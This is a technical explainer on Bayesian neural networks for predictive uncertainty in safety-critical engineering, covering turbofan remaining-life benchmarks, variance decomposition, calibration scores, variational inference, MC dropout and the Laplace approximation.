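# Bayesian neural networks for predicting uncertainty in safety-critical engineering: how weight posteriors are approximated and where the approximations mislead

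## What a Bayesian neural network predicts and how its intervals are scored

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of single values. For each input, it therefore produces a distribution of predictions where an ordinary network produces one. From that distribution an engineer can read a predictive interval, which is a range that should contain the true outcome with a stated probability, such as 95%. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, trace the approach to work by David MacKay in 1992 and Radford Neal in 1995. It appeals to engineers of safety-critical systems because failures are rare, tests are expensive and an overconfident prediction can lead to deaths. Nobody can compute the exact distribution over the weights of a network of practical size, so every working method uses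 an approximation, which can make the interval too narrow or too wide.

For example, turbofans, the jet engines that drive most airliners, wear with every flight, and operators want to know an engine's remaining useful life, the time or number of cycles left before a component fails. In *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics*, Basora, Viens and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict this on N-CMAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated engines that run until they fail. The input is 540 numbers from five minutes of flight: four flight conditions, such as altitude and speed, and 14 sensor readings, each at 30 successive moments. The output is the number of flights left.

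If a network predicts only that an engine has 50 flights left, an operator cannot tell whether to remove the engine after 45 flights or after 20. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023) give the example of a bearing with a predicted life of 120 ± 15 weeks, where the range is a 95% interval. If the distribution is Gaussian, the interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side, so the standard deviation is about 7.7 weeks. If the interval were ± 60 weeks, the best estimate would still be 120 weeks, but a cautious operator who replaces the bearing at the lower limit would do so after 60 weeks instead of 105.

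Sankararaman and Goebel (2013), in *Why is the Remaining Useful Life Prediction Uncertain?*, argue that a remaining-life prediction is not meaningful without its uncertainty. Sensors measure the component's present condition imperfectly, and its future loads are unknown, which they consider the most important source of uncertainty. The model that projects future wear is also imperfect, and the calculation that combines these uncertainties adds further error. They also argue for interpreting the result in Bayesian terms, where a probability is a degree of belief given the evidence and can therefore apply to a particular engine in service or to the weights of a network. Under the frequentist interpretation, a probability is a long-run frequency over repeated trials, so a fixed but unknown quantity cannot have one.

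They warn that simply assigning a Gaussian distribution to remaining life is an error, because wear and the failure threshold may both be nonlinear. All the networks in the turbofan benchmark nevertheless use Gaussian outputs, as most such networks do. This may do little harm far from failure, but near failure a Gaussian with a mean of 10 flights and a standard deviation of 10 puts 16% of its probability on a negative remaining life.

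### From one set of weights to a distribution over weights

A neural network is a function f(x; w) of an input x and a long list of numbers w, the weights. Each unit in the network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. The turbofan network of Basora and colleagues has about 187,000 weights. Ordinary training adjusts the weights until the mean squared difference between predictions and known outcomes is small. It keeps only the resulting list, even though many others may fit the training engines almost as well and give different predictions for a new engine.

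Bayesian training starts from a prior, p(w), a distribution over the weights before the training data come in. Ideally the prior would reflect engineering knowledge, but engineers have no opinions about individual weights, and Nemani and colleagues point out that methods for eliciting expert judgement are hard to use on quantities so abstract and numerous. Most practitioners use a Gaussian centred on zero, with the same spread for every weight, because it is convenient.

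The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability of the training data D if the weights are w. The usual assumption is that each outcome equals the output of the network plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². For N training examples the logarithm of the likelihood is then

log p(D | w) = −N log(σ√(2π)) − Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; w))² / (2σ²).

Only the sum of squared errors in the log-likelihood depends on w, so ordinary training searches for the weights with the highest likelihood. If training also penalises the sum of squared weights, it searches for the peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior.

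The posterior, p(w | D), is the distribution over the weights after the training data have been taken into account. Bayes' rule gives it as

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

To predict the outcome y for a new input x, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

This average is the posterior predictive distribution, and the predictive interval comes from it.

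Both formulas contain an integral over all the weights. In the first, it is the denominator p(D), which is the integral of p(D | w) p(w). These integrals have exact solutions for a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, but a neural network is nonlinear in its weights, so no such solution exists. Computing them numerically over a grid of weight values is also infeasible. With only two values per weight, a network of 1,000 weights would need about 10³⁰¹ evaluations, each a pass through the whole training set, and the turbofan network has 187 times as many weights. Drawing random weights from the prior is impractical too, because almost none of the draws would fit the data.

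If draws from the posterior were available, the integral would be easy to estimate by averaging the drawn networks' predictions. Practical methods therefore either fit a simple distribution to the posterior and draw from that, or produce a set of networks to use in place of posterior draws.

### Splitting the variance

A wide interval can come from aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the outcome that remains even if the model is right, such as sensor noise or differences between two specimens of the same alloy. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model. An operator must plan around aleatoric uncertainty but could reduce epistemic uncertainty with data from more tests.

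The law of total variance separates the two. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues (2018) with its use for this purpose:

Var(y | x, D) = E[Var(y | x, w)] + Var[E(y | x, w)],

where the outer mean E and the outer variance run over the posterior of w. The first term is the noise variance that each network predicts, averaged over networks, and it measures the aleatoric part. The second is the variance of the networks' mean predictions, and it measures the epistemic part.

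For example, three networks drawn from a posterior might predict means of 44, 50 and 56 flights and standard deviations of 8, 8 and 10 flights for the same engine.

- The aleatoric variance is (64 + 64 + 100) / 3 = 76.
- The average prediction is 50, so the epistemic variance is (36 + 0 + 36) / 3 = 24.
- The total is 100, which gives a standard deviation of 10 flights and, on a Gaussian reading, a 95% interval from about 30 to 70 flights.

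The variances add up, but the standard deviations, 8.7 and 4.9, do not.

An interval built from the epistemic part alone would run from about 40 to 60 flights. This narrower interval estimates only the average life of engines with these readings. Nemani and colleagues warn that the two intervals are easy to confuse, and that the narrower one should not be expected to contain noisy outcomes at its stated rate.

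The epistemic part depends on the input. Nemani and colleagues show this with a linear model that has two inputs and two weights. If the weights have posterior standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation ρ, the epistemic variance at the input (x₁, x₂) is

s₁²x₁² + s₂²x₂² + 2ρs₁s₂x₁x₂.

Suppose both weights have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.9, as would happen if the data had determined their sum well and their difference badly. The epistemic variance is then 0.2 at the input (1, 1), 3.8 at (1, −1) and 15.2 at (2, −2). Only the input differs between the three cases. The posterior is the same, and the noise variance does not affect these values.

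This dependence is the main reason to want a Bayesian network in a safety case. Inputs that resemble the training data are called in-distribution, and the rest are out-of-distribution. Basora and colleagues identify three of their 21 test engines as likely out-of-distribution, because the components of those three degrade along paths outside the range of the 33 engines used for development. The epistemic variance should rise for such engines and widen the interval, but whether it does under a given approximation has to be tested.

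Gillis and Trappenberg describe the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either depending on the class of model and the choice of inputs. For example, if engines on short and long routes wear at different rates but the inputs leave out flight length, a network that estimates its own noise would include the difference in the aleatoric term. Adding flight length as an input would remove that uncertainty, which makes it epistemic by definition. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this fault is general, because model bias that the method does not account for inflates the aleatoric estimate and shrinks the epistemic one. If they are right, a small epistemic term is weak evidence that the model is sound.

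*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that the split also uses only variances. If half the drawn networks predict 20 flights and the other half 80, the mean is 50, which no network predicted, and the formula gives an epistemic standard deviation of 30.

Engineers outside machine learning may also use these terms differently. Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, explain that analysts of physical models often bound epistemic uncertainty with an interval rather than give it a probability distribution, whereas Bayesian methods assign probabilities to both kinds of uncertainty. For data-driven models, they list noisy data, gaps in the data, extrapolation, a poorly chosen architecture and the randomness of training as sources of uncertainty,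 and add that analysts can usually quantify these only together.

### The heteroscedastic network as a baseline

Much of this can be had without any Bayesian machinery. A heteroscedastic network is an ordinary network with fixed weights that outputs two numbers for each input, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). Training minimises the average of

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)).

The first term increases with the predicted variance, which keeps the network from reducing the second term by predicting a huge variance everywhere. The second term is large when the squared error is large compared with the predicted variance. For a single example with error r, the sum is smallest when σ² = r², so training moves the predicted variance towards the squared error typical of similar inputs.

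The baseline has two weaknesses. First, it has only one set of weights and so no epistemic term, which means nothing in its construction widens the interval far from the training data. Second, training can stall in regions that the network fits badly. The size of each example's gradient with respect to the predicted mean is its error divided by the predicted variance. For an error of 10 flights, the gradient is 0.4 if the predicted standard deviation is 5, but 0.025 if it is 20. Once the network predicts a large variance in a badly fitted region, the gradients there are small and training does little to improve the fit. Gillis and Trappenberg describe this problem and a reweighted loss that corrects it, citing Seitzer and colleagues (2022).

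In the turbofan benchmark, the Bayesian networks output a mean and a variance, as the heteroscedastic network does, and all the methods share one architecture. Comparing the Bayesian networks with the heteroscedastic one therefore nearly isolates the effect of a distribution over the weights.

### Scoring the intervals

An engineer never observes the true predictive distribution, only one outcome for each prediction. Every score has to work from many such pairs.

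Coverage is the share of true outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. A model is overconfident if its 95% intervals contain 85% of the outcomes, and underconfident if they contain 99.9%. Coverage is easy to understand, but a model can achieve high coverage just by stating very wide intervals. Coverage is also an average, so it can hide differences between groups of cases. If short and long routes are equally common, a model whose intervals contain every outcome on short routes and 90% of those on long routes has 95% coverage overall, but is unsafe on the long routes.

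Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are on average. Basora and colleagues compute it as the square root of the mean predicted variance, measured in flights, so a lower value means sharper predictions. The formula does not use the true outcomes, so sharpness is not useful on its own.

The calibration curve extends the idea of coverage to many probability levels. For a level p, such as 25%, one finds the value below which each predictive distribution puts 25% of its probability, and counts the share of outcomes that fall at or below it. For a calibrated model the share is close to 25%, and likewise at every other level, so the curve of shares against levels follows the diagonal. An overconfident model has too many outcomes in both tails, and its curve lies above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high ones. If the curve lies above the diagonal throughout, the engines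 are failing earlier than predicted, which is the dangerous direction. The root mean square calibration error condenses the curve into one number. With m levels pⱼ and observed shares qⱼ it is

√( (1/m) Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ)² ).

Negative log-likelihood penalises a prediction more the less probability it gave to the observed outcome, so lower is better. For a Gaussian prediction it is ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²), averaged over the test set. This is the same formula as the training loss of the heteroscedastic network, plus a constant. The score is proper, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Its value means little on its own because it depends on the units of measurement. Counting life in tens of flights instead of single flights lowers it by 2.3 without changing the prediction.

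These scores can rank the same models differently. In a small example, two models make the same point predictions for ten engines, and the actual lives differ from the predictions by −40, −12, −9, −6, −3, 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 flights. The standard deviation of every prediction is 10 flights for model A and 20 flights for model B.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Half-width of the 90% interval (flights) | 16.4 | 32.9 |
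| Coverage of the 90% interval | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Coverage of the 50% interval | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Calibration error at the levels 5, 25, 75 and 95% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Sharpness (flights) | 10 | 20 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 4.36 | 4.20 |

The 90% intervals of models A and B have the same coverage, although B's are twice as wide. The 50% intervals show that B is underconfident, and A is better on both calibration error and sharpness. B has the better negative log-likelihood because of a single engine. On the nine engines inside the intervals, A averages 3.60 and B 4.01, but on the engine that failed 40 flights early, A scores 11.2 and B 5.9.

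Both rankings are reasonable. An operator who fears a single early failure has reason to care about the last line of the table, and one who must schedule a fleet, about the interval widths. But negative log-likelihood gives better scores to cautious predictions, as Basora and colleagues also observe. In their benchmark, negative log-likelihood, calibration error and sharpness each rank a different method first.

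Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, examined such disagreements using 13 measures on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets. They trained one deep ensemble (a set of networks whose predictions are pooled) on each dataset, then compared how the measures ranked the datasets. On the real data, the measures formed two groups. Negative log-likelihood, sharpness and ordinary prediction error gave similar rankings. The second group contained measures that compare stated with observed frequencies, such as calibration error, and its ranking was partly the reverse of the first group's.

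But this part of the study ranks datasets, whereas an engineer wants to rank models on one dataset. Some of the reversal may occur only because certain datasets are harder to predict, which raises negative log-likelihood but doesn't necessarily affect calibration. In a second experiment, which is closer to the engineer's problem, Wibbeke and colleagues recalibrated each model's uncertainty with four standard methods and scored it before and after. For nearly every dataset and method, at least one measure improved while another got worse, so anyone who chose the measure afterwards could present almost any adjustment as a success.

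They then introduced errors into predictions that were calibrated by construction. When they cut every predicted standard deviation by 10%, the frequency-based measures almost always detected the error, but negative log-likelihood and related scores mostly changed by less than the 3% that counted as detection. For a calibrated Gaussian model with a standard deviation of 10 flights, this cut raises negative log-likelihood only from 3.72 to 3.73. It also lowers the coverage of the 95% interval to 92.2%, so 78 outcomes in a thousand fall outside the interval instead of 50, which is a serious error for a safety margin. Negative log-likelihood did reliably detect a shift in the predicted means.

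Wibbeke and colleagues recommend the expected normalised calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by their predicted standard deviation, then divides the gap between each bin's predicted spread and its actual root mean square error by the predicted spread. A bin with a predicted spread of 10 flights and an actual error of 15 contributes 0.5, and the score is the average over bins. It can reveal a model that is overconfident only where its predicted standard deviation is smallest, which a single overall coverage figure would hide. On the synthetic datasets, its results still differed from those of most other measures, and Wibbeke and colleagues advise reporting several measures together.

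They also found that the measures become unstable below roughly 500 to 1,000 test samples. The turbofan test set has far more than that, with 144,015 five-minute windows, but they come from only 21 engines. Windows from the same engine share its history of wear, so the number of independent tests is probably much closer to 21 than to 144,015.

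## Fitting a simple distribution to the weights: variational inference, dropout and the Laplace approximation

The posterior over the turbofan network's 187,000 weights is intractable, but a Gaussian that treats the weights as independent needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each. Variational inference searches a family of such distributions for the one closest to the posterior and uses it in the posterior's place. MC dropout does this by randomly removing units, as many networks already do in training. The Laplace approximation derives a Gaussian from the curvature of the loss around the trained weights, without a search.

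### The divergence and the evidence lower bound

Call the simple distribution q(w). The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far it is from the posterior:

KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) = ∫ q(w) log [ q(w) / p(w | D) ] dw.

This is the average, over weights drawn from q, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. It is zero if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute it directly, because the posterior contains the unknown p(D). But Bayes' rule splits log p(w | D) into log p(D | w) + log p(w) − log p(D), and the last term does not depend on w. Therefore

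KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) = log p(D) − { E[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w)) },

where the mean E runs over q. The quantity in braces is the evidence lower bound. It can never exceed log p(D), the log evidence, because the divergence on the left is never negative. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, point out that the bound and the divergence add up to a constant, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. The first term of the bound rewards weights that fit the data, and the second penalises a q that departs from the prior. Since log p(D) remains unknown, an engineer can see the divergence fall during training but cannot see how much of it is left at the end.

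The divergence is averaged over q, not over the posterior, and this affects which q fits best. Suppose the posterior of one weight has two equal peaks at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. A Gaussian that matches only one peak has a divergence of 0.69, the logarithm of 2. A Gaussian with the mean and variance of the whole posterior has a divergence of 3.7, because it puts much of its probability in the empty region between the peaks. Averaging over the posterior would reverse the ranking, with 24 for the first Gaussian and 0.9 for the second, but it would require draws from the posterior, which are not available. Variational inference therefore favours a compact q that stays where the posterior is high, even if it leaves out other networks that fit the data equally well. If those networks make different predictions for a new engine, the epistemic variance will be too small.

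### Bayes by Backprop

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, turned the bound into a training procedure that resembles ordinary training, which they named Bayes by Backprop. Each weight has a mean m and a standard deviation s, and one step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random number ε for every weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
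2. Form the weights w = m + sε.
3. Run the network with these weights and compute the loss log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D | w), whose average over many draws is the evidence lower bound with its sign reversed.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each m and s, and move both a small step downhill.

In practice the optimiser adjusts ρ, where s = log(1 + exp ρ), so that s stays positive. The second step matters most because it puts all the randomness into ε, which makes w a smooth function of m and s, so gradients can be backpropagated as usual.

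Suppose a weight has m = 0.5 and s = 0.2, and the draw ε = −1.5 gives w = 0.2. If the negative log-likelihood has a slope of −3 there, its gradient is −3 with respect to m and (−3) × (−1.5) = 4.5 with respect to s. The step therefore raises the mean and reduces the standard deviation, because a draw far below the mean fitted badly.

Left alone, the data would usually drive s towards zero. The penalty for departing from the prior prevents this. For a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, it is log(τ/s) + (s² + m²)/(2τ²) − ½ per weight, so every tenfold cut in s costs about 2.3. If the negative log-likelihood is roughly a parabola around m with curvature H, the two pressures balance at

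s² = 1 / (H + 1/τ²).

The curvature H is a sum over the training examples, so s shrinks as data accumulate. Two of the other methods below are based on the same formula, written in different notation.

When training on small batches, each batch should carry only a share of the penalty. Equal shares are the simple choice, but Blundell and colleagues got good results by halving the share from one batch to the next. With ten batches, the first carries half the penalty and the last a thousandth. They also used a prior that mixes a narrow and a wide Gaussian, so that most weights stay near zero and a few can be large. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives default standard deviations of 0.1 for the narrow Gaussian and 1.5 for the wide one. Learning the prior's parameters along with the weights gave worse results, because the prior has few parameters and quickly adapts to the poor weights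 of early training, then penalizes moving away from them. In the turbofan benchmark, Basora and colleagues used plain Gaussian priors throughout.

### What the mean-field approximation saves and discards

Bayes by Backprop draws the noise for each weight separately, so its q is a mean-field approximation, which treats every weight as independent of the others. This saves a lot of memory. For the turbofan network, the mean-field approximation needs 374,000 numbers, or 1.5 megabytes at four bytes each. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix also needs a number for every pair of weights, which brings the total to about 17.5 billion numbers, or 70 gigabytes.

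Because q treats the weights as independent, it cannot represent compensation, where one weight can rise if another falls. If two weights have posterior standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of −0.9, the best mean-field Gaussian gives each a standard deviation of only 0.44, because the divergence penalises draws outside the narrow diagonal ridge where the posterior is high. For linear models, the missing correlations provably make intervals too narrow at some inputs and too wide at others. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) argue in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* that compensation also matters in neural networks, because a network needs changes in some weights to offset changes in others if it is to fit two separate clusters of data and stay uncertain between them.

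A full covariance matrix does not guarantee a better result. When Foong and colleagues fitted one to networks with 50 hidden units, it did poorly on standard test sets, probably because the optimisation is harder. Farquhar (2022) argues in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* that using a richer q may often be misguided, because depth can supply the missing correlations. If a signal passes through a weight a and then through b₁ or b₂, its total effect is ab₁ or ab₂, and these products vary together even when a, b₁ and b₂ are independent. According to Farquhar, a mean-field network with three layers of unlimited width can express any predictive distribution under mild conditions. But maximising the evidence lower bound is not guaranteed to select the member of the family with the right predictions, because the bound scores distributions over weights.

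### Reducing the noise in training

Bayes by Backprop usually applies one draw of the weights to a whole batch, and this makes its gradients noisy. Kingma and colleagues show why larger batches help so little. If the examples' contributions to the estimated log-likelihood have variance V and covariance C, the variance of the estimate for a batch of M examples is proportional to

V/M + C (M − 1)/M.

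The first term vanishes as the batch grows, but the second does not, and C is large when all examples share the same random weights. With V = 1 and C = 0.1, increasing the batch from 100 to 1,000 examples reduces the total only from 0.109 to 0.101.

Drawing separate weights for each example would remove the covariance, but a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would then need a million random numbers per example. The local reparameterisation trick of Kingma and colleagues needs only a thousand, because it draws the layer's outputs directly instead of its weights. Before the nonlinearity, each output is a sum of independent Gaussian weights multiplied by the layer's inputs aᵢ, so it is also Gaussian, with mean Σaᵢmᵢ and variance Σaᵢ²sᵢ².

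Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018) introduced Flipout, which also works for convolutional and recurrent networks. It draws one set of perturbations sε for the batch and flips their signs at random for each example. *PUREPath* (2024), which applies Flipout to maps of the cosmic microwave background, states that the perturbations must be independent of each other and symmetric around zero. Sign flips then leave their distribution unchanged, so each example gets a valid draw, and the gradients of different examples become uncorrelated. Wen and colleagues found that the variance of the gradients then fell in proportion to the batch size.

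Both tricks make the optimum easier to reach without changing q or the bound, whereas radial sampling changes q. In many dimensions, almost no draw from a Gaussian lies near its mean. With 187,000 weights of equal standard deviation s, nearly every draw is about 432s from the mean, in a thin shell that Farquhar, Osborne and Gal (2019), in *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks*, call a soap bubble. These distant draws make the gradients noisy. The radial method keeps the random direction but draws the distance from a one-dimensional Gaussian, so many draws land close to the mean. Because the weights share this random distance, they are no longer strictly independent. Farquhar and colleagues reported that the method beat MC dropout and deep ensembles on a medical imaging task and needed less tuning than mean-field training. Basora and colleagues included it in their turbofan benchmark.

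### Richer families

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, model correlations between weights while also saving memory. They write each weight matrix as a product ABᵀ of two thin matrices with r columns each, and apply Bayes by Backprop to the entries of A and B. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and r = 20, this requires 80,000 numbers, compared with 2 million for the mean-field approximation. Weights in the same row share entries of A, and weights in the same column share entries of B, so their uncertainties are generally correlated. Weights that share neither a row nor a column remain uncorrelated. Earlier low-rank methods added correlations to the covariance matrix but kept a separate mean for every weight, so they saved much less memory.

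Their q gives zero probability to every weight matrix of rank above r. Toure and Stephens bound the resulting error in the loss by the size of the singular values that the best rank-r matrix leaves out, which is small if these values decay quickly. The interval does not include this error because q never samples a matrix of higher rank. In their experiments, the method was much better than the mean-field approximation at detecting out-of-distribution inputs and often better calibrated. It used up to 33 times fewer parameters than an ensemble of five networks, but the ensemble sometimes had a better negative log-likelihood on in-distribution data.

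*Denoising Implicit Variational Inference*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), replaces the Gaussian with a more flexible distribution. A small network turns a random input into the mean and spread of a Gaussian, from which the weights are drawn. Over all possible inputs, this gives a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians, which can have several peaks and curved ridges. Sampling from the mixture is easy, but its density can't be computed, and the gradient of the bound requires the slope of the log density. Earlier methods estimated this slope with an inner sampling loop at every step. Wang and colleagues train a second network to predict it, which takes less computation, and prove that the error in the optimisation depends on the second network's accuracy.

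Function-space methods put the prior on the function itself because it is hard to tell what a prior on weights implies about predictions. The prior is usually a Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. An engineer can then specify that wear should vary smoothly with temperature or repeat with the seasons. Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces*, explain that the evidence lower bound keeps its form, but the divergence of q from the prior can be infinite if q puts probability on functions to which the prior gives none. A network with finitely many weights can produce only a small subset of all possible functions, and a Gaussian process may give that subset zero probability. The low-rank method would have the same problem with an ordinary prior on the full weight matrix,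 and avoids this by putting priors on A and B.

Several earlier function-space methods approximate the divergence. Wild and colleagues replace it with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move the probability of one distribution to obtain the other. If a Gaussian shrinks to a point at the centre of a standard Gaussian, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them grows without limit, but the Wasserstein distance approaches 1. The method did very well on standard regression datasets in 2022, but its best q is no longer the one closest to the Bayesian posterior. Wild and colleagues accept this, arguing that priors and likelihoods are never exactly right.

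### Variational learning in large networks

For years Bayes by Backprop worked poorly on anything but small networks, and several theoretical papers suggested that variational methods could not be both accurate and well calibrated. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, argue that the fault lay with the optimiser. Their alternative, IVON, resembles Adam, the standard optimiser for large networks, which adapts the step size of each weight to its past gradients. IVON draws weights w from q, computes the gradient g of the average loss there, and estimates the curvature for each weight as

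g (w − m) / s².

To see why this works, take a parabola with curvature h and its lowest point at m. The gradient at w is h(w − m), so the estimate is h(w − m)²/s², whose average over draws is exactly h. IVON keeps a running average of these estimates, with a correction that prevents negative values. It divides the step for each mean by h + δ, where δ is the strength of the usual penalty on squared weights, and sets

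s² = 1 / (λ(h + δ)).

If λ is the number of training examples, this is the same balance between data and prior as in Bayes by Backprop above. The curvature is therefore used twice, and s takes almost no extra computation.

Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 language models with up to 773 million parameters from scratch. The largest reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW, a common version of Adam. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, a network trained with IVON classified 77.5% of test images correctly, compared with 75.2% for AdamW and 76.6% for plain stochastic gradient descent. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.022, compared with 0.066 for AdamW and 0.038 for gradient descent. When they used only the means of q, the error was 0.035, so most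 of the improvement over gradient descent came from averaging over q, as expected of a Bayesian method.

They report that IVON needs nearly the same amount of computation as Adam. That holds for their small image network, but the two GPT-2 models they timed took 19% and 23% longer. IVON is also sensitive to the initial curvature value. On a small image task, accuracy was 92.7% with a starting value of 0.5 and no better than guessing with 0.001. Because q is still a mean-field Gaussian, these results show that one can train such a q at scale without losing accuracy, but they are weaker evidence about the width of regression intervals far from the data. More direct evidence comes from a 2021 competition that scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a computationally intensive reference posterior. An ensemble of five networks trained with an earlier version of IVON won.

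*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) uses IVON to fine-tune language models through small low-rank additions to their weights, and reports better accuracy and calibration than AdamW and a Laplace approximation. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) lowers λ to widen q, so that a model tries more varied answers during reinforcement learning. Widening q this way is easy, but once λ differs from the number of examples, the epistemic variance partly reflects the choice of λ.

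### MC dropout and the dispute over its rate

Dropout sets a random share p of a layer's units to zero at each training step and divides the others by 1 − p, so that the average signal stays the same. Engineers normally switch it off for prediction. MC dropout leaves it on, runs the network many times on the same input, and takes the spread of the outputs as epistemic uncertainty.

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) interpreted this practice as approximate Bayesian inference. Removing a unit has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero. Dropout therefore draws from a q in which each such group of weights is either zero, with probability p, or equal to its trained values. Training with dropout and a penalty on squared weights then approximately maximises an evidence lower bound. Gal and Ghahramani derive this for networks of any depth, with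 a stack of Gaussian processes as the underlying Bayesian model. The method is attractive in practice because any network trained with dropout can produce such intervals without retraining or additional parameters.

Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread depends on the dropout rate and need not shrink as data accumulate. Basora and colleagues also report the criticism that the dropout rate does not depend on the data. For example, suppose a network predicts the same remaining life for every engine by adding up 100 equal units, and actual lives average 50 flights with a standard deviation of 10. With a dropout rate of 0.1, the standard deviation of the predictions is about 1.7 flights, however many engines are used for training.

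| Training engines | Posterior standard deviation (flights) | MC dropout, p = 0.1 (flights) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

Dropout underestimates uncertainty with 10 engines and greatly overestimates it with 10,000. Engineers can tune the dropout rate on held-out engines, but scores such as negative log-likelihood measure the quality of the whole predictive distribution, so an error in the epistemic part can go unnoticed if the aleatoric part compensates for it.

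The stronger reply is to learn the dropout rate p by optimizing the variational bound, as Kingma and colleagues had proposed a year before Osband's objection. They multiply each weight by Gaussian noise with mean 1 and variance α = p/(1 − p), so a weight with trained value θ has a Gaussian q with mean θ and variance αθ². Training can then adjust α along with θ. In the example, α is roughly inversely proportional to the number of engines, so the spread shrinks with the square root of that number, as the posterior's does. With 10,000 engines, the standard deviation is about 1 flight. This is still ten times too wide, because q treats the 100 units as independent although the data determine only their sum. Learning the rate answers Osband's objection but does not correct the errors of the mean-field approximation.

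Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer later argued in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that many popular uncertainty methods are poorly suited to problems where each decision affects what comes next. Basora and colleagues relay another criticism, made by the inventors of radial sampling, that MC dropout gives zero probability to almost every setting of the weights. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so an operator cannot use the q fitted this year as the prior for next year's failures.

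### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained to the peak of its posterior, and centres a Gaussian there. The covariance matrix C of this Gaussian is the inverse of the curvature of the negative log posterior. Foong and colleagues use the Gauss-Newton form of the curvature, which needs only first derivatives. If g(x) is the list of derivatives of the network's output with respect to each weight, then

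C = [ Σ g(xᵢ) g(xᵢ)ᵀ / σ² + I/τ² ]⁻¹,

where the sum runs over the training examples, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. With a single weight, this is again 1/(H + 1/τ²). With several, C also records how they compensate for each other. The method looks only at the slope and curvature around one peak, so it leaves out other peaks entirely.

There are two ways to predict from this Gaussian. The obvious one is to draw weights and run the network with them, but this fits badly. In a toy problem of Foong and colleagues, the resulting error bars filled the whole plot. The other way is to replace the network with a linear approximation around the trained weights. The prediction is then Gaussian, with the trained network's output as its mean and the variance

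σ² + g(x)ᵀ C g(x).

The second term is the epistemic part. In a linear model, g(x) is the input x, and with two weights the term becomes the epistemic variance given in the previous section.

On standard test sets in 2019, the linearised form was among the best methods and the sampled form was much worse, even though linearising adds a further approximation. This is probably because the Gauss-Newton curvature is the exact curvature of the linearised model, so the Gaussian is correct for the model that makes the predictions. The predictions also don't depend on the real network at weights far from the peak, where it may behave quite differently. Linearising caused problems for Foong and colleagues with the more common rectified linear units, whose slope jumps at zero, so they had to use smooth units.

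The matrix is the main obstacle because inverting it takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights, and for the turbofan network it has the same 17.5 billion distinct entries as before. *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular shortcut, Kronecker-factored curvature. It ignores correlations between layers and builds each layer's block from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, two matrices with a million entries each replace a block with a trillion.

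The last-layer form goes further and fixes every weight outside the final layer. If that layer has 100 weights, C has only 10,000 entries. With known Gaussian noise, the result is exact given the features that the earlier layers compute. But Rodemann and colleagues call this a different modelling choice, not a solution for the whole network. If the earlier layers map an engine with an unfamiliar fault to the same features as a healthy engine, both get the same interval. The gain can also be small. On a standard image task in Shen and colleagues' experiments, a linearised last-layer Laplace approximation improved an ordinary network's negative log-likelihood from 0.288 to 0.284, while MC dropout reached 0.242 and IVON 0.219.

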